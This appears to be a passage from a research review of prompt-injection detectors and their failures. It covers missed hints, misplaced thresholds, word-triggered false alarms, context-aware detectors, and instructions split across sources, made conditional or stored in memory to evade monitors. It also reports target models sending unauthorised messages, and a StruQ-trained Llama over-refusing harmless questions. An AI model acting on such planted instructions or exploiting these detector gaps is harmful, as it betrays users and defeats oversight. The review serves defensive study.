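This modestly supports giving a detector more of the conversation. Most threads had only two or three messages, so there wasn't much context to use. But the method also used the reply to each message. A detector in an agent could use only the earlier messages, because the reply doesn't exist yet when the agent has to decide what to do.

### Contrary evidence from toxic comments

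Context has made less difference in the related task of detecting toxic comments online. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos et al., 2020) found that seeing the context changed people's labels for only a small share of comments, and that classifiers gained little from it. If context matters as little for detecting instructions, a classifier that ignores it loses very little accuracy.

There are reasons to think they partly do. Most insults are insulting in nearly any conversation, and an instruction for a model to discard its rules is suspicious in nearly any document. Most harmless text is plainly harmless. A detector that only has to separate these two groups may gain almost nothing from seeing the user's request, and the results for deliveries show that extra context can even make it less accurate.

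But toxicity depends mostly on the comment itself, whereas an instruction's authority depends on its source and the task. The sentence about the completed report reads the same whoever put it there. Most people who post abuse also aren't looking for the wording a classifier handles worst. An attacker who knows that a detector struggles with ambiguous instructions can write only those, so context would matter for every text in the attack, even though it matters for only a small share of texts overall. The toxicity result therefore seems a fair guide to open overrides but a poor one to instructions that look routine.

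It is also an average over all comments, and the average effect can be small even when the effect on the texts that matter is large, as in the earlier worked example.

### Language models and hints

Target models have to interpret hints too. In *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test on the same idea as the report example, putting one sentence into two situations. One pair uses the sentence "It's nice outside." In the first situation, a husband says it when his wife, who is getting ready to go out, asks about the weather. In the second, she says it to him when he has been lying on the sofa all day. The first remark gives information and the second suggests going out.

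The test had 120 such pairs in Korean. A third of the hints were directives, and the others were promises or expressions of feeling. Twelve models and 52 Korean adults chose the speaker's intention from four options, so random guessing would score 25%. One option was always the reading that fitted the other situation.

| | Literal remarks | All hints | Hints that were directives |
|---|---|---|---|
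| People | 75.2% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2% | 74.7% | 63.3% |
| Mistral-large | 83.6% | 55.6% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | 30.6% | 25.8% |

Most of the models scored far higher on literal remarks than on hints, and Mistral-large's gap of 28 points was typical. Only Claude 3 Opus, like the human participants, did slightly better on hints. Directives were the hardest kind of hint for both people and models.

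Part of the gap comes from a tendency to choose the literal reading rather than from a difference in ability. A model that always took remarks literally would score 100% on the literal half and 0% on the hints. People more often made the opposite mistake of reading hints into plain statements. The average over both halves is a fairer comparison, and by that measure Mistral-large's 69.6% is much closer to the human 77.6%.

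At least one label in the answer key may also be wrong. In one item, a member of staff tells people queuing outside a restaurant that the food has sold out. Koo and colleagues count this as a suggestion to go elsewhere, but all 52 people and all 12 models chose "providing information". By contrast, 51 of the 52 people and ten of the models understood "It's too cold", said by someone pointing at an air conditioner, as a request.

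The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the scores are out of date. Current models can carry out software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so it would be surprising if they still missed simple hints, such as those about air conditioners. The results are more useful for comparing models of the same period. On implied directives, Claude 3 Opus scored 63%, while Claude 3 Haiku, a much smaller model from the same company, scored 18%. Haiku did worse than guessing because it tended to choose the literal option. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, since Mistral's small and large models scored almost the same on these items.

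### The same task with different social framing

In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on social cues, not just whether they understand them, by keeping the task fixed and changing only the words that framed it. They gave a model two harmless but contradictory instructions, such as to summarise the benefits of renewable energy in bullet points and to summarise them in a single paragraph. Both were in the same user message, so neither had more authority. Without any framing, the five models they tested tried to follow both instructions in 75% to 97% of cases.

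They then put a short phrase in front of the second instruction. The 400 phrases averaged eight words and covered 13 strategies, including claims of rank, urgency, appeals to fairness and fictional settings. None changed the task. A separate model classified the responses, and its labels matched the researchers' own on all 200 responses they checked.

Extra words in that position could have caused some of the effect, so Geng and colleagues also tried nonsense text of similar length. Models followed only the second instruction 1.4 to 3.3 times as often with the meaningful phrases as with the nonsense. The ten most effective phrases worked in 74% to 85% of cases, and the ten least effective in under 11%. Largely the same strategies were strong across the five models.

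The smallest model, Mistral-7B, was the least affected. It followed the framed instruction in 27% of cases, compared with 44% for Mistral-24B and 60% and 64% for two much larger Qwen models. Geng and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B was worse at picking up social cues, not better at resisting them, but they didn't test this. Kimi-K2 doesn't fit a simple link between ability and compliance, because it is a strong model but followed the instruction in only 40% of cases. The researchers suggest that its training for agent work taught it to separate background information from instructions.

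These phrases were explicit, so a text-only detector could learn to recognise many of them. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about injections, because both instructions came from the user. It is relevant because it shows that a few words that contain no task can change what a target model does, and that the size of this effect can differ greatly between models used for similar purposes.

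### When the target model understands more than the detector

An attacker's hint does direct harm only if the target model understands it. If only the detector understands it, the worst result is an unnecessary alarm. Hints are dangerous when the target understands them and the detector doesn't, which could become more common as target models improve while small classifiers stay roughly the same.

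Builders choose small classifiers because they are fast and cheap to run, which limits how large the classifiers can become. Meta also narrowed the definition behind Prompt Guard 2 to explicit overrides, so recognising hints is outside the model's task, regardless of its language ability. Llama 3 8B, which did no better than guessing on implied directives in Korean, has about 90 times as many parameters as the core of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. A small model trained for one task can beat a general one many times its size, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to expect a compact classifier to recognise hints well without special training.

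A wider gap in understanding does not necessarily mean more harm, because a better model may also be better at judging whether to act. If 100 unauthorised hints reach an agent whose detector misses 90% of them, regardless of whether the agent would understand them, 90 go undetected.

| | Older target | Newer target, same judgement | Newer target, better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints the target understands | 40 | 80 | 80 |
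| Of those, hints the detector misses | 36 | 72 | 72 |
| Share of these the target acts on | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Unwanted actions | 18 | 36 | About 7 |

The figures are invented, but real models could behave like either of the two newer targets. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test with requests from colleagues, GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models could surely understand the plainly worded requests, so they probably differed in judgement. A builder therefore can't infer the risk from a target model's general ability, and has to test the model on unauthorised hints with the detector in place.

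None of the studies above gave the same hints to a detector and a target model, so the size of the gap between them can only be inferred. The simplest way to narrow it is to use a judge about as capable as the target, but this costs more and adds delay. A probe is cheaper, and the hidden states it reads may register a hint whenever the target does. Both would still need information about where the hint came from. A judge may correctly interpret "The client still hasn't had the contract" as a demand to send it, but whether the agent should comply depends on whether the writer is the user's manager or a stranger who wants the contract.

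## Controlled experiments on detectors: the same instruction in different surroundings

A detector can miss an instruction for reasons that have little to do with understanding language, such as a threshold that suits one kind of text but not another. To find out why a score is low, experimenters keep an instruction fixed and change the text around it, or keep the meaning harmless and change a few words. Their results point to several faults, only one of which is a lack of context.

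### Fixed thresholds and changing attacks

Biswas tested Protect AI's classifier and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 as their developers released them. The fixed thresholds described earlier, which aim for 1% false alarms, were set using 399 harmless prompts of the kind users type. They were very low, between 0.004 and 0.028.

The documents came from BIPIA, and Biswas put one instruction at the end of each e-mail or table. In 60 cases the instruction inserted a scam or misinformation, so its wording was harmful in itself. In another 150 it changed the form of the model's answer, for example by switching to another language or replacing words with emoji. A user might well type a mild instruction like that, but here it counts as an injection because a stranger put it in a document that the user only wanted the model to read.

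| Attacks missed | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Injections typed as prompts | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Harmful instructions in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Mild instructions in documents | 69% | 69% | 97% |

All three classifiers did well on jailbreaks, so they aren't weak in general. The effect of wording was clearest in the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, which missed 22% of the harmful instructions but 69% of the mild ones in the same kinds of document.

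The classifiers also raised false alarms on documents with nothing added. Protect AI's classifier flagged 40% of these documents, but only 31% of those with a mild instruction added. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 3% of each group. An alarm from either classifier was therefore not evidence that a document contained a mild instruction.

Most of the missed attacks scored well below the classifiers' thresholds, which were themselves low. Their average scores were roughly 0.001 to 0.007, depending on the classifier and the kind of attack. Some deployments send uncertain cases to a person or a slower model, but that would not have helped here because these scores didn't look uncertain.

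Calibration, a common check on a detector's scores, can also fail to reveal the problem. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the texts it scores at 0.2 are attacks. On the test set with harmful instructions, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an average calibration error of only 0.06, because most of the documents were harmless and it scored them low. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.91.

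Biswas then ran the attacks on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, which had to summarise the documents without any other defence. The attacks worked in 41% and 43% of cases. The attacks that the two larger classifiers missed worked about as often as the ones they caught, so the classifiers weren't just missing attacks that would have failed anyway.

BIPIA's attacks also include ordinary requests, such as asking for a book recommendation. Biswas left these out, reasoning that a detector is arguably right to score them low. In an earlier trial that included them, the attacked and harmless documents had almost the same average score. But a request for a book recommendation is still a prompt injection if a stranger plants it in an e-mail to steer the user's assistant. Leaving out such requests removed many of the attacks that are hardest to recognise from their wording, which probably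 lowered the miss rates.

### Wording and surroundings varied separately

To find out why the classifiers missed so much, Biswas gave them mild and harmful instructions, each both alone and inside a fixed set of documents. These are the average scores:

| Classifier | Mild, alone | Mild, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
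| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

The average score that Protect AI's classifier gave to mild instructions fell from 0.523 to 0.070 when Biswas put the same instructions into documents. It should have risen, because an instruction that could be a user's own request when it appears alone is probably out of place at the end of someone else's e-mail.

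Putting an instruction in a document also makes the input longer, and length alone might lower the score. Biswas therefore surrounded the same mild instructions with up to 600 characters of either coherent, harmless text or neutral padding. At 600 characters, Protect AI's average score was 0.007 in the coherent text and 0.600 in the padding. Since the instructions and lengths were the same, the difference must come from the kind of surrounding text.

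Biswas attributes the drop to the coherence of the surrounding text. That may be right, but coherent prose differs from padding in other ways. It has a topic and resembles the harmless examples in a classifier's training data, while padding may look like the odd strings that appear in some attacks. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences caused the drop.

A detector can reasonably take an instruction's surroundings into account. It should give "Chop the onions finely" a low score in a recipe, for example. But Protect AI's classifier seems to lower an instruction's score in any ordinary prose, whether or not the instruction belongs there.

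Biswas concludes more generally that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to inserted instructions as such. This fits the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, which scored mild instructions near zero and harmful ones somewhat higher, but not Protect AI's classifier, which scored mild instructions higher than harmful ones when they stood alone. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model barely distinguished the two kinds outside a document.

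These tests were exploratory, because Biswas designed them after seeing the main results. All the documents came from one benchmark, and the instruction was always at the end. The documents were also very short. The 250 inputs Biswas measured had a median length of 19 tokens, about one sentence. Real e-mails are longer, and the padding test suggests that more ordinary prose would lower Protect AI's scores further.

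### Missing information or a misplaced threshold

The thresholds came from typed prompts, so they might be wrong for documents. Biswas checked this by choosing new thresholds that flagged about 1% of the harmless documents. The three classifiers then missed 99%, 96% and 100% of the mild instructions. These results were worse than before because the old thresholds had flagged more of the harmless documents.

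No other threshold would have made these detectors effective. The area under the ROC curve was 0.42 for Protect AI's classifier and 0.62 and 0.58 for the two Prompt Guard 2 models, where 0.5 is chance. If attacked and harmless documents have similar scores, any threshold lets through many attacks or flags many harmless documents.

Biswas found a different problem with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model asked to judge whether each text contained a prompt injection. Its area under the curve was 0.909 for mild instructions in documents, but it missed 80% of these attacks at the threshold set on typed prompts.

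That threshold was too high for documents. The judge flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones, while Biswas had aimed for 1%. It gave low scores to both kinds of document but usually scored the attacked ones higher, so a lower threshold would catch more attacks. Biswas calls this purely a failure of calibration. The evidence supports that diagnosis, but Biswas doesn't report how many attacks the judge would catch at a 1% false-positive rate.

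Like the classifiers, the judge had no context, since its question didn't include a user's request or the source of the text. Its area of 0.909 shows that the documents' words contained enough evidence to identify most of the attacks. The small classifiers had the same evidence but didn't use it, so their failure on this test isn't an example of the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any text-only detector can achieve.

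A builder who finds that a detector misses many attacks can look for three faults, which need different repairs.

| Fault | How to recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | Attacks mostly score above harmless text, but below the threshold | Choose a threshold for each kind of text |
| Unused evidence | Another detector does much better with the same text | Better training data or a more capable model |
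| Missing information | The same text needs different labels in different situations | Give the detector more context |

One detector can have all three. Biswas's test couldn't show whether a detector lacked information it needed, because each document had a single label. The high miss rates in that test are a good reason not to rely on these classifiers for mild instructions, but they don't measure how much worse a detector performs when it can't see the user's request.

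### False alarms on harmless prompts

A detector that relies on wording can also make the opposite error. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a programmer asking whether it is all right to ignore a warning in some code. Protect AI's classifier flagged the question as an injection, and its attention weights were concentrated on the word "ignore".

To measure how often this happens, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts. They first picked words that ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of attacks than in a collection of ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security experience then removed words that had no real connection with attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences using the remaining words, 113 with one of them, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people checked that the sentences were safe.

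Li and Liu ran detectors on these prompts and on attacks from two other benchmarks:

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| First Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Lakera Guard, a commercial service | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, a filter for harmful content | 0.3% | 28.3% |

The first Prompt Guard caught nearly all the attacks, but it also flagged nearly every harmless prompt. At the thresholds in Biswas's tests, its two successors, the Prompt Guard 2 models, flagged 19% and 13% of the same harmless prompts, while Protect AI's classifier flagged 46%.

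Llama Guard 3 had almost no false alarms, but it looks for dangerous content, and many injections contain none. The newer filters in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) are also designed to find harmful requests rather than injected instructions, so their low false-alarm rates are not evidence that they can detect injections. Granite flagged 1.8% of the NotInject prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0% and 2.7%.

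A person can tell that most NotInject prompts are harmless without knowing anything about the user or the application. The false alarms are therefore another case where the classifier fails to use evidence in the text, and Li and Liu showed that training can reduce them. They first trained a classifier and then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so if the classifier flagged one, it had learned to give that token too much weight. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch.

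The detector flagged 12.7% of NotInject prompts, down from 35.7%, and caught 77.4% of attacks, up slightly from 76.0%, without receiving any additional context. These results probably overstate the improvement on real text, because Li and Liu made the new training sentences in much the same way as the test, with the same language model and the same pattern of one, two or three suspicious words.

The finished classifier, later known as PIGuard, flagged the harmless message "Password updated." in Liu's tests. That message contains none of the usual override phrases, so removing a bias towards certain words in typed prompts did not stop false alarms on tool output.

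In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on the 113 NotInject prompts that each contain three suspicious words, before and after deleting those words.

| Detector | Ordinary safe prompts flagged | Flagged with the suspicious words | Flagged after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
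| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| deepset's classifier | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Deleting the words removed more than half of the false alarms from Protect AI's classifier and Prompt Guard 2, which is strong evidence that the words caused them. Lakera Guard still flagged nearly half of the prompts after the deletion, and deepset's classifier flagged almost all of them with or without the words. Something else about the prompts must have triggered these two detectors, such as the topic or the broken grammar left by the deletion. Li and colleagues conclude that the words cause false alarms in prompt guards in general, which fits these two results badly.

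The figures for Lakera Guard also conflict with the earlier study. If it flagged 12.4% of all 339 prompts in 2024, it flagged about 42. Even if all 42 had been in the group of 113, the rate for that group would have been 37%, not 58.5%. The two teams may have used different settings, or the company may have changed the service between the studies. A published error rate for a commercial detector can go out of date even when the test stays the same.

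Li and colleagues found a related pattern in models trained to resist injections. They gave the models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A version of Llama 3 trained with a method called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions but 90% of the second. The original Llama 3 refused 0.5% of the first and 4% of the second. In many training sets the injected instruction comes after the legitimate text, so a model can learn to treat whatever comes later as an injection. The study tested target models rather than detectors, but a detector trained on similar examples could learn the same cue.

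### A detector that compares the text with the user's request

The experiments so far changed the text but gave the detector no information about what the user wanted. AlignSentinel (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the three-class detector mentioned earlier, uses that information. Jia, Wang and colleagues observe that most detectors treat every instruction in outside material as an attack. Their counterexample is a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker. The checker returns suggestions such as "use active voice for clarity", which have the form of instructions but are what the user needs.

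AlignSentinel therefore sorts inputs into three classes: those with a misaligned instruction, which tries to override or redirect the task; those with an aligned instruction, which is consistent with the task; and those with no relevant instruction. The task comes from what Jia and colleagues call the higher-priority instruction. This is the user's request when the input is a tool output, and the operator's system prompt when the input is a user's message.

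The detector reads the target model's attention weights, which are numbers that describe how strongly each token draws on each earlier token. A model has many attention heads in each of its layers, and every head has its own weights. Let x be the tool output and s the user's request, with |x| and |s| tokens. For every pair made up of token i in the output and token j in the request, AlignSentinel collects the weights from all the heads into one list, z(i,j). The simpler of two versions averages these lists over all the pairs:

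z̄ = (1 / (|x|·|s|)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ z(i,j)

A small neural network turns the average, z̄, into a probability for each of the three classes. The average has the same length however long the texts are, but a few unusual pairs can have little effect on it. The other version passes each list through part of the network before averaging, which gives those pairs a better chance of affecting the result.

Existing benchmarks had few aligned instructions, so Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a new one. It has ten simulated agents in each of eight areas, including shopping, coding and messaging. They trained a detector on eight of the agents in an area and tested it on the other two. They ran this test separately on tool outputs and on users' messages that contradicted the operator's rules.

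In the tool outputs, Prompt Guard 2 missed between 70% and 100% of the misaligned instructions, depending on the area. AlignSentinel's error rates were at most 1% in every area. The table gives the average miss rates over the eight areas for these and three other detectors, with false alarm rates in brackets.

| Detector | What it uses | Missed in tool outputs | Missed in users' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
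| Prompt Guard 2 | The text | 89% (0%) | 98% (0%) |
| Retrained DeBERTa classifier | The text | 5% (1%) | 17% (13%) |
| Probe on changes in hidden states | The text and the higher-priority instruction | 24% (20%) | 27% (18%) |
| AttentionTracker | The text and the higher-priority instruction | 15% (9%) | 80% (1%) |
| AlignSentinel | The text and the higher-priority instruction | Under 1% (under 1%) | Under 1% (under 1%) |

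Prompt Guard 2 and AlignSentinel differ in more than their use of context, so the contrast between them is weaker evidence for the value of context than it looks. Jia and colleagues trained AlignSentinel on examples from their own benchmark but used Prompt Guard 2 as released. Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to find explicit overrides, which most of the misaligned instructions probably weren't.

### What a text-only classifier could do with the same data

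The retrained DeBERTa classifier makes a fairer comparison. Jia and colleagues trained it on the same examples as AlignSentinel but gave it the tool output without the user's request, so it is strictly context-free. It missed only 5% of the misaligned instructions in tool outputs, with 1% false alarms, and made no errors in four of the eight areas.

Training on similar examples therefore accounts for about 84 of the 89 percentage points between Prompt Guard 2 and AlignSentinel. The other 5 or so may not be due to context either, because AlignSentinel also uses the internals of a model with eight billion parameters, far more than DeBERTa has. This remaining gap may also be smaller, since a summary elsewhere in the paper gives AlignSentinel average miss rates of 2% to 5% on tool outputs, which would put it close to the text-only classifier. Those averages are hard to reconcile with the results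 for each area.

Access to the user's request did not guarantee good results either. The probe can use the request because it compares the target model's hidden states before and after that model reads the tool output. The researchers trained the probe on the same data, but it still made many more errors than the classifier that saw only the text.

The way GPT-4o wrote the benchmark may explain why text alone was nearly enough. For each user request, it produced two tool outputs in a single answer, one plain and one with a helpful tip. It wrote the misaligned instructions separately, in batches for each agent. Some misaligned examples contain the injected instruction but no normal tool output. In the published examples, the aligned instructions are advice about using the results, while the misaligned ones read like new requests from a user. A classifier could learn that difference in style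 without learning anything about the user's task.

Jia and colleagues could test this by pairing one tool output in the benchmark with two user requests, as in the report example, so that the output's instruction suits one request and conflicts with the other. Any advantage for AlignSentinel over a text-only classifier would then be due to the request. They didn't run such a test on tool outputs.

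Their test on users' messages comes closer. The operator's system prompt states a rule, such as not to write code with endless loops, and the user's message either agrees with it or contradicts it. The text-only classifier did much worse here, missing 17% on average and 72% in the teaching area. This is the paper's best evidence that the higher-priority instruction helps. The evidence is still imperfect, because a message that contradicts a safety rule often sounds permissive or risky in itself, which may be how the classifier caught as many as it did.

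AlignSentinel also did well on IHEval, a benchmark by other researchers, so it hadn't learned only patterns specific to GPT-4o. It made almost no errors on tool outputs, but in users' messages it missed 4% to 16% of misaligned instructions, depending on the version and the underlying model. Jia and colleagues don't report IHEval results for the text-only classifier, so it isn't clear whether it would have done as well. Using three classes contributed little. A version with only two, misaligned and everything else, missed at most 3% of misaligned instructions in any area and had a false alarm rate of at most 4%.

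AlignSentinel compares an instruction with the request but not with the instruction's source, so even a perfect version could miss the sentence an outsider planted in the report example.

The recipe for the text-only classifier came from *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025). In their experiments too, the detector received only the document. They took passages from two collections of reading-comprehension questions, left 40% unchanged and inserted an instruction at the beginning, middle or end of the rest. Their trained detectors performed well on similar documents and rarely flagged harmless ones, but raised more false alarms on documents from a different collection. Encyclopaedia-style passages seldom contain instructions, so any instruction is a reliable sign of an attack in this data, though it would not be in a mailbox or a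 set of manuals.

Chen and colleagues took the instructions they inserted from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary tasks for language models. Li and Liu also used Alpaca, but for harmless prompts. The same sentence can therefore be a harmless example in one training set and part of an attack in another. Both labels are reasonable, because the sentence is a user's request in Li and Liu's data and an instruction in someone else's document in Chen and colleagues' data.

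### How far rankings depend on the test

A detector's rank can change completely with the choice of harmless examples. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda trained a range of detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on three unseen collections. The first combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions, the second combined injections with the harmless prompts from NotInject, and the third was a large, more conventional benchmark of injections.

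A different detector did best on each set of prompts. Performance was measured by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each of the two classes and then averages the two scores, with 1 being perfect. A DeBERTa model did best on the harmful requests, with 0.75. A detector that combined sentence meanings with hand-written rules did best on the conventional injections, with 0.73. The simplest method did best on the NotInject collection, with 0.81. It weights the words and word pairs in a prompt by how distinctive they are and ignores their order in the sentence.

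This is surprising because Li and Liu designed NotInject to defeat detectors that rely on words. The likely reason is that the attacks came from another source and differed from the NotInject prompts in their general vocabulary. A word-based method can separate two sources without recognising an attack. When Akinrele and Gowda added special indicators for override phrases and similar cues, which NotInject's harmless prompts imitate, the score dropped from 0.81 to 0.62.

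Protect AI's classifier, used as released, scored 0.72 on the conventional injections and 0.45 on the NotInject collection. With 5% false alarms allowed, it caught 33% of the attacks in the conventional test and 0.3% in the NotInject test. Either test alone would mislead a developer about the classifier's performance.

The ranking also depends on the measure. With 1% false alarms allowed on the NotInject collection, DeBERTa caught 35% of attacks and the word-based method caught 23%, which reverses their order. This difference is uncertain because DeBERTa's results varied widely with the training data. Its detection rate at 5% false alarms averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across three training samples from the same pool.

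Some detectors rank prompts well overall but catch few attacks at low false-alarm rates. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that poor calibration is the cause, though they note that they didn't run a dedicated test of it. The cause seems to be different, because they took these detection rates from the ROC curve, which already uses the best threshold for each false-alarm rate. Rescaling the scores therefore couldn't improve them. On the NotInject collection, the word-based method had an area under the curve of 0.92 but caught only 23% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, because a few harmless prompts scored higher than most of the attacks. A new threshold wouldn't fix this, although it would have recovered much of the judge's performance in Biswas's test.

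In the study, results on one test were a poor guide to results on another. All the texts were separate prompts, so the study can't show how much a user's request or a surrounding document would have changed the rankings.

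## Experiments with instructions that are divided, conditional or delayed

In the tests described so far, the detector received a complete instruction that took effect immediately. Attackers can also split an instruction across several sources, make it depend on a later event, or get the agent to store it in memory and act on it in another session.

Suppose a web page gives an address for the records office, and an e-mail says that completed reports go to the records office. A detector is right to pass each statement, but together they may lead an agent to send the report to a stranger. If the e-mail instead asks for a copy once the user has approved the report, nothing happens when the agent reads it, and the user's later "Approved" is also harmless by itself. If the agent saves a note that reports go to that address, the note may look like the user's own preference a week later.

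| Kind of instruction | What one passage lacks | What a detector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | The other parts | The whole document (rung 2), or the session if the parts come from several sources (rung 4) |
| Conditional | Whether the condition has been met, and who authorised the action | The document for the wording (rung 2), the session for the rest (rung 4) |
| Stored | Where the memory came from | A record of the source that stays with the memory (rung 4) |

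Most tests of monitors that read whole conversations involve users trying to misuse a model, so some of the evidence below applies only indirectly to prompt injection.

### Long documents and fixed windows

A detector can miss even an undivided instruction in a long document. Of the 14 detectors that Liu ran as documented, ten process only the beginning of a text longer than their limit, usually 512 tokens. The other four split the text into segments and take the highest score.

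*LongPIBench* tested nine detectors on papers, CVs, code changes and e-mail threads of thousands of tokens. Every attack was a message that claimed to come from someone in authority. These are the ranges over the four kinds of document:

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 0% | 100% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| First Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
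| AttentionTracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |

Truncation would explain Protect AI's result if the attacks came after the first 512 tokens. Prompt Guard 2's false alarms are harder to explain. If it flagged each segment at the same rate as it flagged harmless tool outputs in Liu's tests, a document of 20 segments would have an 11% chance of a false alarm, far below the observed 41%. Something about these documents, or about how the benchmark ran the model, must also have raised the rate.

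*LongPIBench* also tested one fixed attack with increasing amounts of the surrounding paper. Against a defence that detects and removes injections, the attack worked in 13% of cases when the input was only the abstract and in 45% when it was the full paper.

Segment length affects some detectors much more than others. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) scored 300 harmless contract passages at 24 lengths, starting at two tokens. By 24 tokens, deepset's classifier flagged nearly all of them. The first Prompt Guard flagged short fragments more often than longer ones, and its flag rate fell by 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. Most detectors almost never flagged a passage at any length.

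Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured how false alarms build up with a small classifier that scores every 15-word window and takes the maximum. At a fixed threshold it flagged 6% of harmless 20-word documents, 31% of 100-word documents and every 2,000-word document. It still ranked attacked documents above harmless ones almost perfectly, so this was a misplaced threshold. To keep the false-positive rate for a document of N windows at α, each window can have a rate of only

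1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

An overall error rate of 5% across 400 windows corresponds to a rate of about 0.013% per window. This assumes that errors in different windows are independent, which is only roughly true because the windows overlap.

### Divided instructions

The cheapest way to look for a divided instruction is to keep the existing detector and accumulate its scores over the session. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested a standard method for this:

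gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

Here sₜ is the score of passage t, k is the typical score of a harmless passage, and the monitor raises an alarm when the running total g gets too high. Suppose k is 0.43 and the threshold for a single passage is 0.50. Four passages with scores of 0.48 trigger no individual alarms but bring the total to 0.20. Passages that score 0.42 add nothing to the total, however many there are.

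Accumulation reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 on nine attacks that were mostly concentrated in one place, compared with 0.77 for single passages. Taking the highest score in each session did about as well. Corll then divided instructions into four weak parts. Accumulation separated these attacks from harmless controls with an area of 0.71 for one kind of task, but only 0.17 for a broader set of actions, because the detector scored the parts no higher than ordinary text. The last two figures are unreliable because each is based on only three or four attacks, but it follows from the formula that accumulation can't create a signal that is missing from the detector's scores.

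Larger studies of jailbreaks fit this explanation. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a monitor that matches suspicious phrases across a conversation. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. In 15 of its 54 misses, harmless opening turns had diluted the score. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports on an accumulating monitor applied to conversations in which each turn is polite and unremarkable. It caught 12.1% of the successful attacks and flagged 15.1% of the clean conversations.

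A language model that reads everything together could in principle notice how the parts combine. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared a judge that saw one session at a time with one that received all the messages from all sessions in order. Both judges' detection rates were about half as high on a set of attacks rewritten to look harmless within each session as on a set with many distracting messages. The full record fit in the model's context, so truncation wasn't the cause. A third design gave the same model only the 50 most suspicious fragments, and its detection rate held up on both sets.

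The full record contains everything the 50 fragments do, so the second judge failed to use evidence it already had. But each set had only 54 scenarios, all the judges came from one model family, and Azarafrooz, who works at a security company, designed both the benchmark and the method that performed best. Joining the messages also created a risk that harmless turns from separate sessions could combine into an injection against the judge.

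*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of linking separate records, though it concerns users who spread a hacking task over many accounts. The monitor scores each request, groups similar requests from different accounts, and has a language model review a group once enough suspicious evidence has built up. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the campaigns while refusing something in 1.5% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same refusal rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% and the ordinary one 75%, with false alarms between 2% and 3% for both. The grouping relies on the requests being similar, and the parts of a divided injection may not be.

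### Judging an answer together with the question

To block jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic previously used one classifier for users' prompts and another for the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, explains that attackers could split a request into fragments within the prompt, or have the model answer in disguised terms that make no sense without the prompt. Each classifier could then classify its half of the exchange as harmless.

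They replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it, along with the prompt. Later versions screen all traffic cheaply and send only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Testers paid to break the systems produced these results:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
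| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

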